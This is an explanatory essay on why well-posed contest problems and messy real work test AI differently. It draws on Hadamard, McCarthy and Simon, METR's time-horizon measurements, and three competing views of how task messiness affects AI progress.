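# Well-Posed Contest Problems and Messy Real Work as Tests of AI

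## What a contest problem settles in advance and a work task leaves open

The statement of a well-posed problem fixes what counts as a solution and includes what a solver needs to find one. In an ill-structured problem, the solver also has to work out the goal, the allowed moves or the relevant facts. Many of the best-known tests of artificial intelligence (AI) consist of well-posed problems, largely because a program can grade the answers, but much paid work is ill-structured. AI models now do extremely well on some of the hardest well-posed problems, and researchers disagree about how much anyone can infer from that about ordinary jobs.

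Two tasks show the difference. Here is a problem in the style of a mathematical olympiad:

> How many ordered pairs of positive integers (x, y) satisfy 1/x + 1/y = 1/2026?

And here is a request that a manager might send to an employee at a company with a website:

> Find out why sign-ups fell last month and fix it.

The answer to the olympiad problem is 9. Clearing the fractions and rearranging gives (x − 2026)(y − 2026) = 2026². Both factors must be positive, because two negative factors would each have an absolute value below 2026, so their product would be less than 2026². Each positive divisor of 2026² therefore gives exactly one pair. Since 2026 = 2 × 1013 and 1013 is prime, 2026² has nine positive divisors.

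The setter of a contest problem settles several things before any student sees it. The statement is complete, down to the word "ordered", which settles whether (x, y) and (y, x) count once or twice. There is one right answer, so a grader can check the student's answer against a key, though olympiads that ask for proofs use a marking scheme instead. The student needs no facts beyond school mathematics. The setter has already solved the problem, so the student knows that a solution exists and that a good contestant can reach it in the time available. Nothing about the problem changes while the student works, and the student has nobody to consult, persuade or wait for.

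The sign-ups request settles none of this in advance. "Sign-ups" could mean new accounts, accounts with a confirmed email address or paying customers, and these numbers can move in different directions. "Fell" could mean since the month before or since the same month a year ago. "Fix it" might mean repairing a broken form or getting the old number back by any means. There is no answer key either. The manager will judge the result, partly by unwritten criteria, such as whether the repair annoys existing customers or raises the count by letting in fake accounts.

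The facts are also scattered. Some are in the website's logs, some are in the record of software releases, and the decisive one may be in the memory of a colleague who switched something off. There may be no solution, because the fall may be due to chance or to a competitor's price cut, which no change to the form will undo. The website also keeps changing during the investigation, because other people go on releasing software and running advertisements. The employee will probably need access from one colleague and permission from another before changing anything.

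Messiness here means the features of real tasks that tests usually remove, such as vague goals, missing context, changing conditions and other people. Four kinds recur in the evidence on AI. The first is context the worker has to gather, that is, knowledge of a project, organisation or client that the task's instructions do not contain. The second is ambiguous requirements, such as "fix it". The third is unstated standards, which experts would apply to the work but the instructions do not mention. The fourth is coordination with people whose knowledge, consent or help the worker needs.

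### Hadamard's three conditions

The term "well-posed" comes from the mathematics of physics. *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (Almasy, 2009) traces the idea to a 1902 paper by Jacques Hadamard on partial differential equations, which describe how a quantity such as heat varies over space and time. Hadamard at first required that a solution exist for any data and that it be the only one. In work published in 1923, he stressed a third condition, that the solution change continuously with the data, so that a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the solution. Richard Courant was the first to state all three conditions together.

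The third condition matters because measurements always contain some error. *Blindspots of empiricism in the discovery of chaos theory* (Park, 2026) describes Hadamard's reasoning that if an outcome depends on differences too small for anyone to observe, the system will appear to run on pure chance. In 1901 Hadamard wondered whether the stability of the solar system was an ill-posed question for this reason.

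In Hadamard's standard example, which uses Laplace's equation in two dimensions, shrinking the disturbance in the data makes the disturbance in the solution larger. If the solution has the value (1/n)cos(nx) and zero slope in the y direction along the line y = 0, then the only solution is (1/n)cos(nx)cosh(ny), where cosh grows about as fast as an exponential. For n = 10, the ripple is 0.1 high on the line and about 1,100 high at a distance of 1 from it. For n = 20, the ripple is half as high on the line but about 12 million high at the same distance.

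A small change in the data can also change a contest answer a lot. In the olympiad problem, replacing 2026 with 2027 changes the answer from 9 to 3, and replacing it with 2028 gives 75. This does no harm because the contestant has the exact number. But the employee looking into sign-ups has counts that include automated visitors and duplicates, so a diagnosis is not much use if it changes when somebody filters out one day of suspicious traffic.

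Almasy distinguishes direct problems, which go from a cause to its effect, from inverse problems, which go from an observed effect back to an unknown cause. A direct problem typically meets Hadamard's conditions for being well-posed, but the corresponding inverse problem typically does not, because very different causes can have nearly the same effect. "Find out why sign-ups fell" is an inverse problem, since a broken form and a cancelled advertising campaign could lower the monthly total by the same amount. Almasy's "golden rule" for inverse problems is to look for approximate solutions that satisfy extra constraints from the physics of the situation, which means using information that the measurements do not contain. The employee does something similar by asking the marketing department whether the campaign ran.

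The parallel is limited because Hadamard's ill-posed problems are still fully specified in equations. A problem can fail his conditions without having a vague goal, and the modern use of "well-posed" for contest problems is looser than the mathematical one.

### McCarthy: a problem is well-defined if there is a test

Half a century after Hadamard's first paper, the computer scientist John McCarthy offered a definition with machines in mind. *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, written in 1952 and published in 1956, calls a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may run forever on a wrong one.

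A Turing machine, an idealised computer, can carry out any such test. This let McCarthy treat all well-defined problems as one problem: given a function f that some machine computes and a target value r, find an input n such that f(n) = r. For the problem of finding a single pair that solves the olympiad equation, f returns 1 when 1/x + 1/y = 1/2026 and 0 otherwise, and r is 1.

In principle, one simple machine can solve every solvable problem of this kind. It tries all possible inputs in order, switching between them so that it never gets stuck on a computation that does not end. McCarthy compared this to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays. The machine is impractically slow, has no way to measure how close it is to a solution, and runs forever if no solution exists. Contestants avoid that last difficulty because the problem's author guarantees a solution, but employees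 have no such guarantee, so part of the skill of their job is deciding when to stop looking.

McCarthy added that some worthwhile problems are not well-defined. Their answers are more or less satisfactory, and there is no way to decide in a reasonable time whether an answer could be better. Explaining a fall in sign-ups is usually a problem of this kind. In a 1982 commentary, McCarthy also pointed out that the paper's methods used no common sense and no facts about the problem's subject, and recalled working mostly on methods that used both in those years.

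McCarthy's test is part of the problem's definition, but that doesn't mean the solver can easily run it during the work.

### Simon: most of the structure comes from the solver

By the time Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, took up the subject, researchers were using "ill structured" for whatever was left over once they had set the well-structured problems aside. Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, collected the requirements that people had proposed for a well-structured problem:

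1. There is a definite criterion for testing a proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. A "problem space" can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
3. The same kind of space can represent every legal move, and every move the solver might consider.
4. It can also represent any knowledge that the solver may acquire about the problem.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects with complete accuracy.
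6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

Simon then argued that hardly any problem meets the listed criteria. Even in formal logic, which looks like the ideal case, a good prover may borrow an analogy or a model from outside the logic, and no one can list all such resources in advance. In chess, the best move exists in principle, but no player can compute it, so players rely on rough estimates, and each reply from the opponent changes the problem.

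Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The client names a few needs and a budget, "which the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2," according to Simon. There is no test for a good design and no complete list of materials or shapes. The architect makes progress by splitting the job into parts. For the heating system, the architect recalls that the rooms should stay at 70°F, looks up the coldest likely weather and the heat loss through the walls, and then has a fairly ordinary engineering calculation. Simon describes the problem as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. Splitting the job is risky because a decision about one part can undo an earlier decision about another, and the architect may not notice.

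Large organisations work in much the same way. Simon quotes an account from the 1920s of how the British navy designed a battleship. The knowledge for the whole ship was spread over many people in about fourteen departments, each with a relatively clear task. The hardest stage came when the departments' requirements conflicted and they had to meet and agree on compromises.

From these cases Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and cannot be formally defined. Problems in the world are mostly ill-structured, and they become well structured as someone prepares them for a solver. Simon saw merit in the claim that much of the effort of problem solving goes into structuring the problem and only a fraction into what follows, but rejected the stronger claim that structuring is all the real work. If it were, someone given a series of similar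 puzzles would find only the first one a problem.

Whoever writes a contest problem has already structured it, so a contest score measures performance on the work that remains. Suppose an engineer investigates the sign-ups and reports that confirmation emails have failed to reach one mail provider since the release of the 12th. "Make these emails arrive" is close to a contest problem because it has a clear test and a known place to look. A capable AI model might well solve it in minutes. How much credit the model deserves for "fixing sign-ups" depends on how much of the job the engineer had already done.

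Simon was optimistic about what this meant for AI. He thought a machine that could solve well-structured problems would need a large memory and the ability to keep revising its picture of the problem to solve ill-structured ones, but no fundamentally new mechanism. Four decades later, the psychologist Stephen Reed (2016) compared puzzles, classroom exercises and design problems in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, and agreed with Simon. Reed found that the same principles of information processing apply to all of them, though they apply differently as problems become more ill structured. This finding concerns the kind of mechanism a solver needs, not how well a particular AI model will do. A model could be built on the right principles and still do much worse on the house than on the heating calculation.

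### Well posed does not mean easy

Whether a problem is well posed depends on how it is stated, not on how hard it is. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state: apart from the negative even integers, every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and mathematicians tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

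On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that all the steps were valid.

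There were other such results in 2026. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, and the value of one variable fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard even to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all constraints can be satisfied at once from those in which hardly any can, so in practice there is probably no efficient method for doing so. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra also helped to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, down from the previous record of 240.

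Unlike contest problems, open problems like these come with no guarantee that a proof exists. Nobody could promise Alpöge one, since the hypothesis might have been false. By Simon's standards, these problems are also less well structured than they look, because a proof may need concepts that nobody has thought of yet. But the question was fixed, no other department held facts needed to answer it, and a computer could judge the result. The proofs are very strong evidence of how well AI can handle difficult problems, but they involved almost none of the messiness in the sign-ups request.

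Scores on mathematics tests have followed the same pattern. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems by professional mathematicians, with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the current version of Tier 4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. These scores leave little room to tell the best models apart on this test.

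The same announcement includes much lower scores on some tests of professional work. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks. These scores don't show that messiness explains the whole gap, because percentages from different tests are not on the same scale. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions with fixed answers, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools. So a well-posed test can still be far from solved, and a low score on a work-like test could have several causes.

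### Agents and time horizons

Much of the evidence on real work concerns agents, which are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line, files or a browser. A model is acting as an agent when it searches the website's logs, edits the form and runs the tests, but not when it answers the olympiad problem in one reply.

The research organisation METR measures agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take, has each agent attempt the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is

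p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

A hypothetical agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours and b of about 1.06. Its predicted success rate is 90% on tasks that take an expert 15 minutes, 50% on two-hour tasks and 10% on 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is about 32 minutes, so the time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required.

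The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, not by how long the agent works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate can combine tasks the agent always completes with tasks of similar length that it always fails. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, which were becoming too easy for stronger models.

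METR chose length partly because the usual measure, how few people can solve a problem, gave odd results. In AXRP's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, recorded in September 2025, the METR researcher said that models could answer olympiad questions that very few people can, yet often failed at tasks slightly harder than booking a flight. Models have improved a great deal since then. Rein also said that much of the challenge in the real world is working out what you should be doing, and this remark has dated less.

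METR's tasks mostly leave out that challenge. They come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designed them to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check. The people who set the human times also start without background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. This makes it hard to say how long the sign-ups request is. It might take twenty minutes for a colleague who remembers the release of the 12th and two days for a newcomer. METR has also given tasks a messiness score from 0 to 16, which counts the listed messy features each one has, to capture some of what length leaves out.

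## Three views of what messiness means for AI progress

METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most economically valuable work, but people who agree on the facts about these tasks can still disagree about what follows from them. On the barrier view, results on clean tasks are poor evidence about messy work. On the fixed-penalty view, messiness lowers AI's success rate without slowing its growth, so success on messy work follows success on clean tests after a delay. On the checking view, AI does well wherever the worker can test a result quickly, at little cost and as often as wanted, and this matters more than messiness in general.

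### The barrier view

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, that METR's benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The argument starts from five differences between METR's tasks and real ones, which METR's own researchers listed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon. A program scores every METR task, and the agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks make the agent economise on a scarce resource, few punish a single mistake, and the surroundings usually stay the same until the agent changes them. The sign-ups request differs from METR's tasks in nearly all these ways.

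Automatic scoring is probably the main reason tests leave out messy work. A program can score a result only if someone has specified its form in advance, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. To turn "Find out why sign-ups fell and fix it" into a test task, the test's author must first define a sign-up and plant a cause to find, which is much of the structuring that Simon described.

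Witkin also points out that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of METR's tasks. METR had said that its messiness factors capture differences between its tasks and hard real-world ones. Witkin therefore thinks there is a strong case for treating this result, rather than the famous rising curve, as METR's main finding.

Other organisations' tests are selective too. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in a US government database. They had a language model label each of about 10,000 sampled tasks with the fields of work and skills it involves. Agreement was about 90% on 90 examples that two people also checked.

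The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, so physical work does not explain the shortage of tests. The benchmarks concentrate on the skills of getting information and working with computers, and barely cover interacting with others, which most jobs involve. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", since researchers favour fields where tasks are easy to state and results are easy to verify. The tasks are also often narrow, with 27% requiring only one skill.

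These figures show which work researchers test, not how well AI does the rest. A model might draft contracts well even if nobody had built a legal benchmark. Supporting the barrier view also requires a reason to think the missing features are hard for AI.

*Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, offers one view. When it appeared in 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, yet billions of people were still writing their own emails, most of which take far less time than that. The essay goes through some emails that its author had received. To answer one about a possible job, a model would have needed to know whether the author wanted the job and was free to talk. To follow up on a project, it would have needed to know what two people had said in an earlier conversation. Models could already write reasonable-sounding prose, but they did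 not know the facts and preferences that these replies depended on. It is easy to give a model access to a calendar, but giving it access to everything said in a corridor would mean recording people for much of the day, with obvious problems for privacy.

Epoch AI's essay also argues that horizons differ widely between fields. If researchers had applied the method to chess in the early 1990s, they might have measured horizons of hours or days for computers. Those results would have been a very bad guide to how soon computers could do other work.

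Its remaining argument concerns reliability. A one-hour horizon at 50% success shrinks to about 15 minutes at 80%, and many jobs require a success rate higher than 80%. If b is 1 in the formula for METR's success curve, the odds of success are inversely proportional to the length of the task. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so the task can last only 1/99 of an hour, or about 36 seconds. METR's data are too thin to support an estimate at such high success rates, as the essay notes, but the horizon clearly shrinks as the required success rate rises.

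Epoch AI does not go as far as Witkin. In its essay, it rejects the reading that AI could do most of what people do in an hour, but it accepts METR's evidence of exponential improvement on software benchmarks and gives more weight to the seven-month doubling time than to the current horizon. That position is compatible with a much more optimistic conclusion about messy work.

### The fixed-penalty view

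If AI capability grows exponentially, a constant handicap costs a fixed amount of time. Suppose an agent's horizon on clean tasks is h₀ today and doubles every D months, so that after t months it is h₀ × 2^(t/D). If messiness divides the horizon by a constant k, the horizon on messy tasks is (h₀/k) × 2^(t/D). The messy horizon then reaches any given length later than the clean one by

delay = D × log₂ k

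The length of the task does not appear in the formula, so the delay is the same for day-long work as for month-long work.

Kwa and colleagues made this argument in an appendix, writing that long-range forecasts are "much more sensitive to changes in doubling rate than to constant factors". Their example was OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and an assumed doubling time of 218 days. A working month is 167 hours, about 257 times as long, so o1's successors would reach it after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add one doubling and delay the milestone by 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

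Growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's latest doubling time as 3.6 months. A 20-fold penalty is about 4.3 doublings, which take 16 months at this rate and 31 months at the older one.

| Messiness divides the horizon by | Doublings needed to catch up | Delay if the horizon doubles every 218 days | Delay if it doubles every 3.6 months |
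|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 24 months | 12 months |
| 20 | 4.3 | 31 months | 16 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 48 months | 24 months |

Penalties of this size are plausible. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real issues from METR's own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models of the time succeeded about as often as expected from the contractors' times, and less often than expected from the maintainers' times. So a lack of context had much the same effect as making the task longer, as the fixed-penalty view would predict.

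The sample was tiny, though, and one result doesn't fit well. Maintainers took under five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, but the models failed at this task in all of their roughly 30 attempts.

Another argument is that longer horizons will eventually remove some of the messiness. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees often start being useful after about a month. An AI that could handle a month of work might learn its way around an organisation as a new employee does. Finding out which release broke the sign-up form is itself a task, and an agent with a long enough horizon could spend days on it.

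Witkin responds to a version of the constant-handicap argument, which defends METR's graph by saying that even if the human times are wrong, they are all wrong in the same way, so the growth rate is still right. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven. A specialist couldn't do the very short tasks much faster than METR recorded, but might finish a supposedly long task in a fraction of the recorded time. The true range of task lengths would then be narrower than METR's, and AI would have advanced through fewer doublings in the same period.

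METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest. Suppose METR has overstated the length of the longest tasks tenfold and the shortest not at all, with the error rising evenly on a logarithmic scale in between. The true ratio is then 1,000, which is three factors of ten instead of four, so a doubling time of seven months becomes a little over nine. Even if Witkin's objection is right and the error is this large, growth would be slower but would continue.

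A reanalysis of METR's data supports the same conclusion. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because an error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, that could also change the doubling time, but the analysis could not test for this.

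The human completion times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, which now matter most. When METR (2026) revised its task collection that January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

### If messy work improves more slowly

The fixed-penalty view requires a reliable growth rate on METR's tasks. It also requires AI to improve at the same rate on messy work, because the delay formula holds only while k stays constant.

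Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours on clean tasks and 48 minutes on messy ones, a 20-fold gap. The clean horizon doubles every 3.6 months and passes one working month after about 12 months. If the messy horizon doubles just as fast, it gets there 16 months later, in month 28. If it doubles only every 7.2 months, it gets there in month 55. In that slower case, the delay grows with task length, and the gap doubles every 7.2 months, reaching 63-fold after one year and about 200-fold after two. The messy horizon could also level off and never reach one working month.

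Both cases begin with the same 20-fold gap, so a comparison at a single date cannot distinguish them. The 30% ceiling that Witkin cites shows only that the models of early 2025 did badly on METR's messier tasks, which the fixed-penalty view also predicts. METR's finding that success rose about as fast on its messier tasks as on its cleaner ones is more relevant, and it favours a fixed penalty.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is widening. Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures on AI use inside two companies, drawn from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and a Google model report. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies in-house horizons of about 12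 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

Evidence of this kind could defeat the fixed-penalty view, but it is not yet decisive. The larger number in each ratio is a horizon projected from a general index of AI capability rather than one METR measured, so part of the gap could come from the projection. Four months is also a short time to establish a growth rate.

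Success rates can also mislead anyone trying to tell whether the penalty is constant. Take a two-hour task, a success curve with b of 1.06, and a penalty that divides the horizon by 20 throughout:

| Horizon on clean tasks | Success on a clean two-hour task | Success on a messy two-hour task | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| 9 hours | 83% | 17% | 66 |
| 40 hours | 96% | 50% | 46 |
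| 800 hours | 99.8% | 96% | 4 |

The ratio between the two horizons never changed, although a reader would conclude from the first two rows alone that messy work was falling behind, and from the last two alone that it was catching up.

The formula also assumes that every doubling is about equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A tenfold penalty could set a weak model back very little and a stronger one a lot.

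### Cautions from inside METR

METR's researchers hold the fixed-penalty view with reservations. Kwa and colleagues wrote that the differences between their tasks and real ones cast doubt on whether the rapid improvement would generalise. In a January 2026 note on METR's website, one of the paper's main authors went further, listing conclusions that readers should not draw from time horizons.

Several of the cautions concern the size of the penalty. By METR's method, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models interpreted images poorly. If horizons for software and for screen use both double every 3.6 months, screen use lags by 19 to 24 months. Even a single model's horizon is uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a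 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Training may also distort the measured growth rate, because AI companies can train a model on any task that a program can grade. To keep its tests from overstating real performance, METR would have to build more realistic gradable tasks than the companies use in training, which is hard, according to the note. This is a possible mechanism for the barrier view. If training improves the gradable part of work faster than the rest, the clean horizon will grow faster than the messy one, and k will increase.

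The note also questions what very long horizons would mean. None of METR's tasks involves a continuing exchange with a person, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. METR's data therefore do not show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could work alone for three years or would need as much feedback from a manager as an employee does. Nor does a 50% horizon mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly when failures are damaging or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation either, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

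The note's author still stood by the long-run growth rate, then one doubling every six to seven months, and by the projection that AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2030. Within the year, METR was reporting a doubling time little more than half as long. This faster growth favours the fixed-penalty view in one way, because it shortens every delay. But METR also found that month that the trend was "somewhat sensitive to task composition", and a trend that depends on which software tasks are chosen might well differ for work other than software.

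### The checking view

A job can be messy and still be easy to check. Someone moving a large old program to a new programming language may face undocumented code and thousands of special cases, but can run the old program's tests after every change. Other jobs are small and clearly stated but hard to check, such as choosing the better of two headlines for a campaign that will run once.

On the checking view, AI does well at jobs whose output can be checked, however large they are. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and others have collected evidence for this. According to an emptysqua.re blog review of METR's paper, the main question about a month-long task is whether you "have a test oracle", a procedure for determining whether the output is right.

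Quick, easy checking helps an agent during the work because it can try something, see it fail and try again. Kwa and colleagues found that models often could not tell whether their solution was correct when they had no unit tests or answer-checking script. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, the agent had to identify a hidden function while using probes sparingly. Such a task has a definite answer that a program can score, so the difficulty did not come from a vague goal.

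The other stage is training, where companies use reinforcement learning to improve models by rewarding successful attempts. In coding or mathematics, a program can supply millions of these rewards. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that this is harder when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction.

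Easy checking is different from automatic scoring, because a program may be able to grade a result that the worker could not test. In the sign-ups case, an agent can send itself a confirmation email in seconds, but it may take months to learn whether the repair drove away existing customers.

The three views lead to different expectations about the evidence:

| Question | Barrier view | Fixed-penalty view | Checking view |
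|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI success fall as the messiness score rises? | Yes, and steeply | Yes, much as if the task were longer | Mainly where the messy feature makes checking harder |
| How does AI do on a large, messy job that is cheap to check? | Badly | About as well as on a longer clean job | Well |
| How does AI do on a clean job that is costly to check? | Well | Well, if the job is short enough | Badly |
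| What happens when a request lacks context or detail? | Success collapses, and stronger models help little | Success drops, and stronger models make up the loss | It depends on whether the agent can discover a wrong guess |
| Do reviewers accept work that passes automatic tests? | Often not, even as test scores rise | Less often, but acceptance rises with test scores after a delay | Often not, where the agent cannot test the reviewer's standards |
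| How does AI cope with coordinating with people? | Badly, because clean tests neither measure nor develop the skill | Worse than with working alone, but improving as fast | Badly where reactions are slow and the agent cannot try again |
| What happens to the gap between clean and messy work over time? | It widens, or messy work stalls | The ratio between horizons stays about the same | It narrows where checking becomes cheap and persists elsewhere |

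## Scoring messiness: does AI success fall as it rises?

In 2025 METR scored its tasks for messiness and found that AI success fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra messy feature, after allowing for task length. The barrier view and the fixed-penalty view both predict some fall. A 2026 analysis of newer models, which used different features but much the same tasks, found almost no pattern. The two results conflict less than they seem to, and neither covers tasks as messy as the request about sign-ups.

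### From yes-or-no labels to a slope

Kwa and colleagues scored two of METR's task collections. HCAST had 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench had seven research problems in machine learning, each set at eight hours.

The researchers listed 16 features that might make real tasks systematically harder than METR's and that they expected to affect AI performance. Two contractors and one researcher then marked which features each task had. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has.

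Comparing these scores directly with success rates would be misleading, because messier tasks tend to be longer and AI does worse on longer tasks anyway. The researchers therefore used the excess success rate:

excess success = observed success − success predicted from the task's length

The prediction comes from METR's success curve for each model. If the curve predicts a 50% chance of success on a task and the agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts, its excess success is −20 percentage points.

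The last step was a regression, which finds the straight line that best fits a set of points. Each point stood for one HCAST task, placed according to its messiness score and its excess success. The line has the form

excess success = a + b × messiness score

and the best fit had b = −0.081, so each extra point of messiness went with a fall of about 8.1 percentage points. R² was 0.251, which means that the score accounted for about a quarter of the variation in excess success between tasks. That is a lot for a crude count of features, but it leaves three quarters unexplained. The average score across both collections was 3.2, and no task scored above 8.

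The paper defines excess success in two ways. The messiness graph uses the difference given above, while an appendix comparing models divides that difference by the predicted rate. If the success rate predicted from task length is 50% and the agent achieves 40%, the excess is −10 percentage points by the first definition and −20% by the second. The 8.1 slope comes from the graph, so it is in percentage points. Someone who read it as a ratio would conclude that an extra messy feature lowers this agent's success rate by only about 4 points.

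Raw success rates on individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.7 between pairs of models, and excess success rates still had a correlation of 0.38. Different models therefore tend to do unexpectedly badly on the same tasks, so something besides length makes tasks hard for AI in general. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's later data also suggests this. When an AI attempted the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if length alone set the chance of success. Messiness is an obvious candidate for this other factor.

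### The 16 features, applied to two examples

Four of METR's features concern how someone judges the result and whether the agent can check it. Three concern the cost of mistakes, and four concern surroundings that change or work against the agent. Three cover where the task comes from, what the agent has to find out and whether the situation is unusual. The last two concern agents that alter themselves, which rarely comes up in office work but matters to METR because it studies dangerous capabilities.

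The table paraphrases METR's definitions in that order. The ratings in the last two columns are illustrative and not METR's.

| Feature | A task gets the point if | Sign-ups request | Olympiad problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not purely automatic scoring | a person has to judge some of the result or check that the agent obeyed the rules | Yes | No |
| Scoring not fully described | the agent lacks information about the scoring, and this leaves the best course of action uncertain | Yes | No |
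| Implicit requirements | a result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for its purpose, and the scoring checks for this | Yes | No |
| No means of checking provided | the agent must do substantial work to check its own answer | Yes | Yes |
| Limited resource | success depends on careful use of something the agent cannot replenish, such as a fixed number of guesses | No | No |
| Hard to reset | the agent cannot easily get back to the starting position | Arguable | No |
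| Irreversible mistakes | a fairly weak worker in the field would have more than a 20% chance of doing permanent damage in the first half of the work | Arguable | No |
| Changing environment | the surroundings change in ways that matter, even if the agent does nothing | Yes | No |
| Unclear cause and effect | it is hard to tell whether the agent or something else caused an effect | Yes | No |
| Opponents | another agent or program exploits weaknesses in the work | Arguable | No |
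| Real-time coordination | the agent must coordinate with others as events happen, or manage several live processes at once | Arguable | No |
| Real-life source | the task comes from real work or represents it, and nobody has cut it down to an easier part | Yes | No |
| Information seeking | the agent must gather information that it could not be expected to know | Yes | No |
| Novel situation | an unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty | No | Arguable |
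| Self-modification | the agent must change its own code or build itself a new tool | No | No |
| Self-improvement | the agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks | No | No |
| **Total** | | **8 to 12** | **1 or 2** |

The doubtful cases show that the labels involve a lot of judgement. An engineer can undo a change to the sign-up form in minutes, but cannot unsend an email mistakenly sent to every customer. Spammers will exploit a form that lets in fake accounts, though beating them is not the purpose of the job. Getting permission from a colleague might require a live conversation or just a message. Even the olympiad problem's one clear point depends on who is solving it. A contestant with pen and paper cannot easily confirm that the answer is 9, but an agent that can run code could count the pairs in moments.

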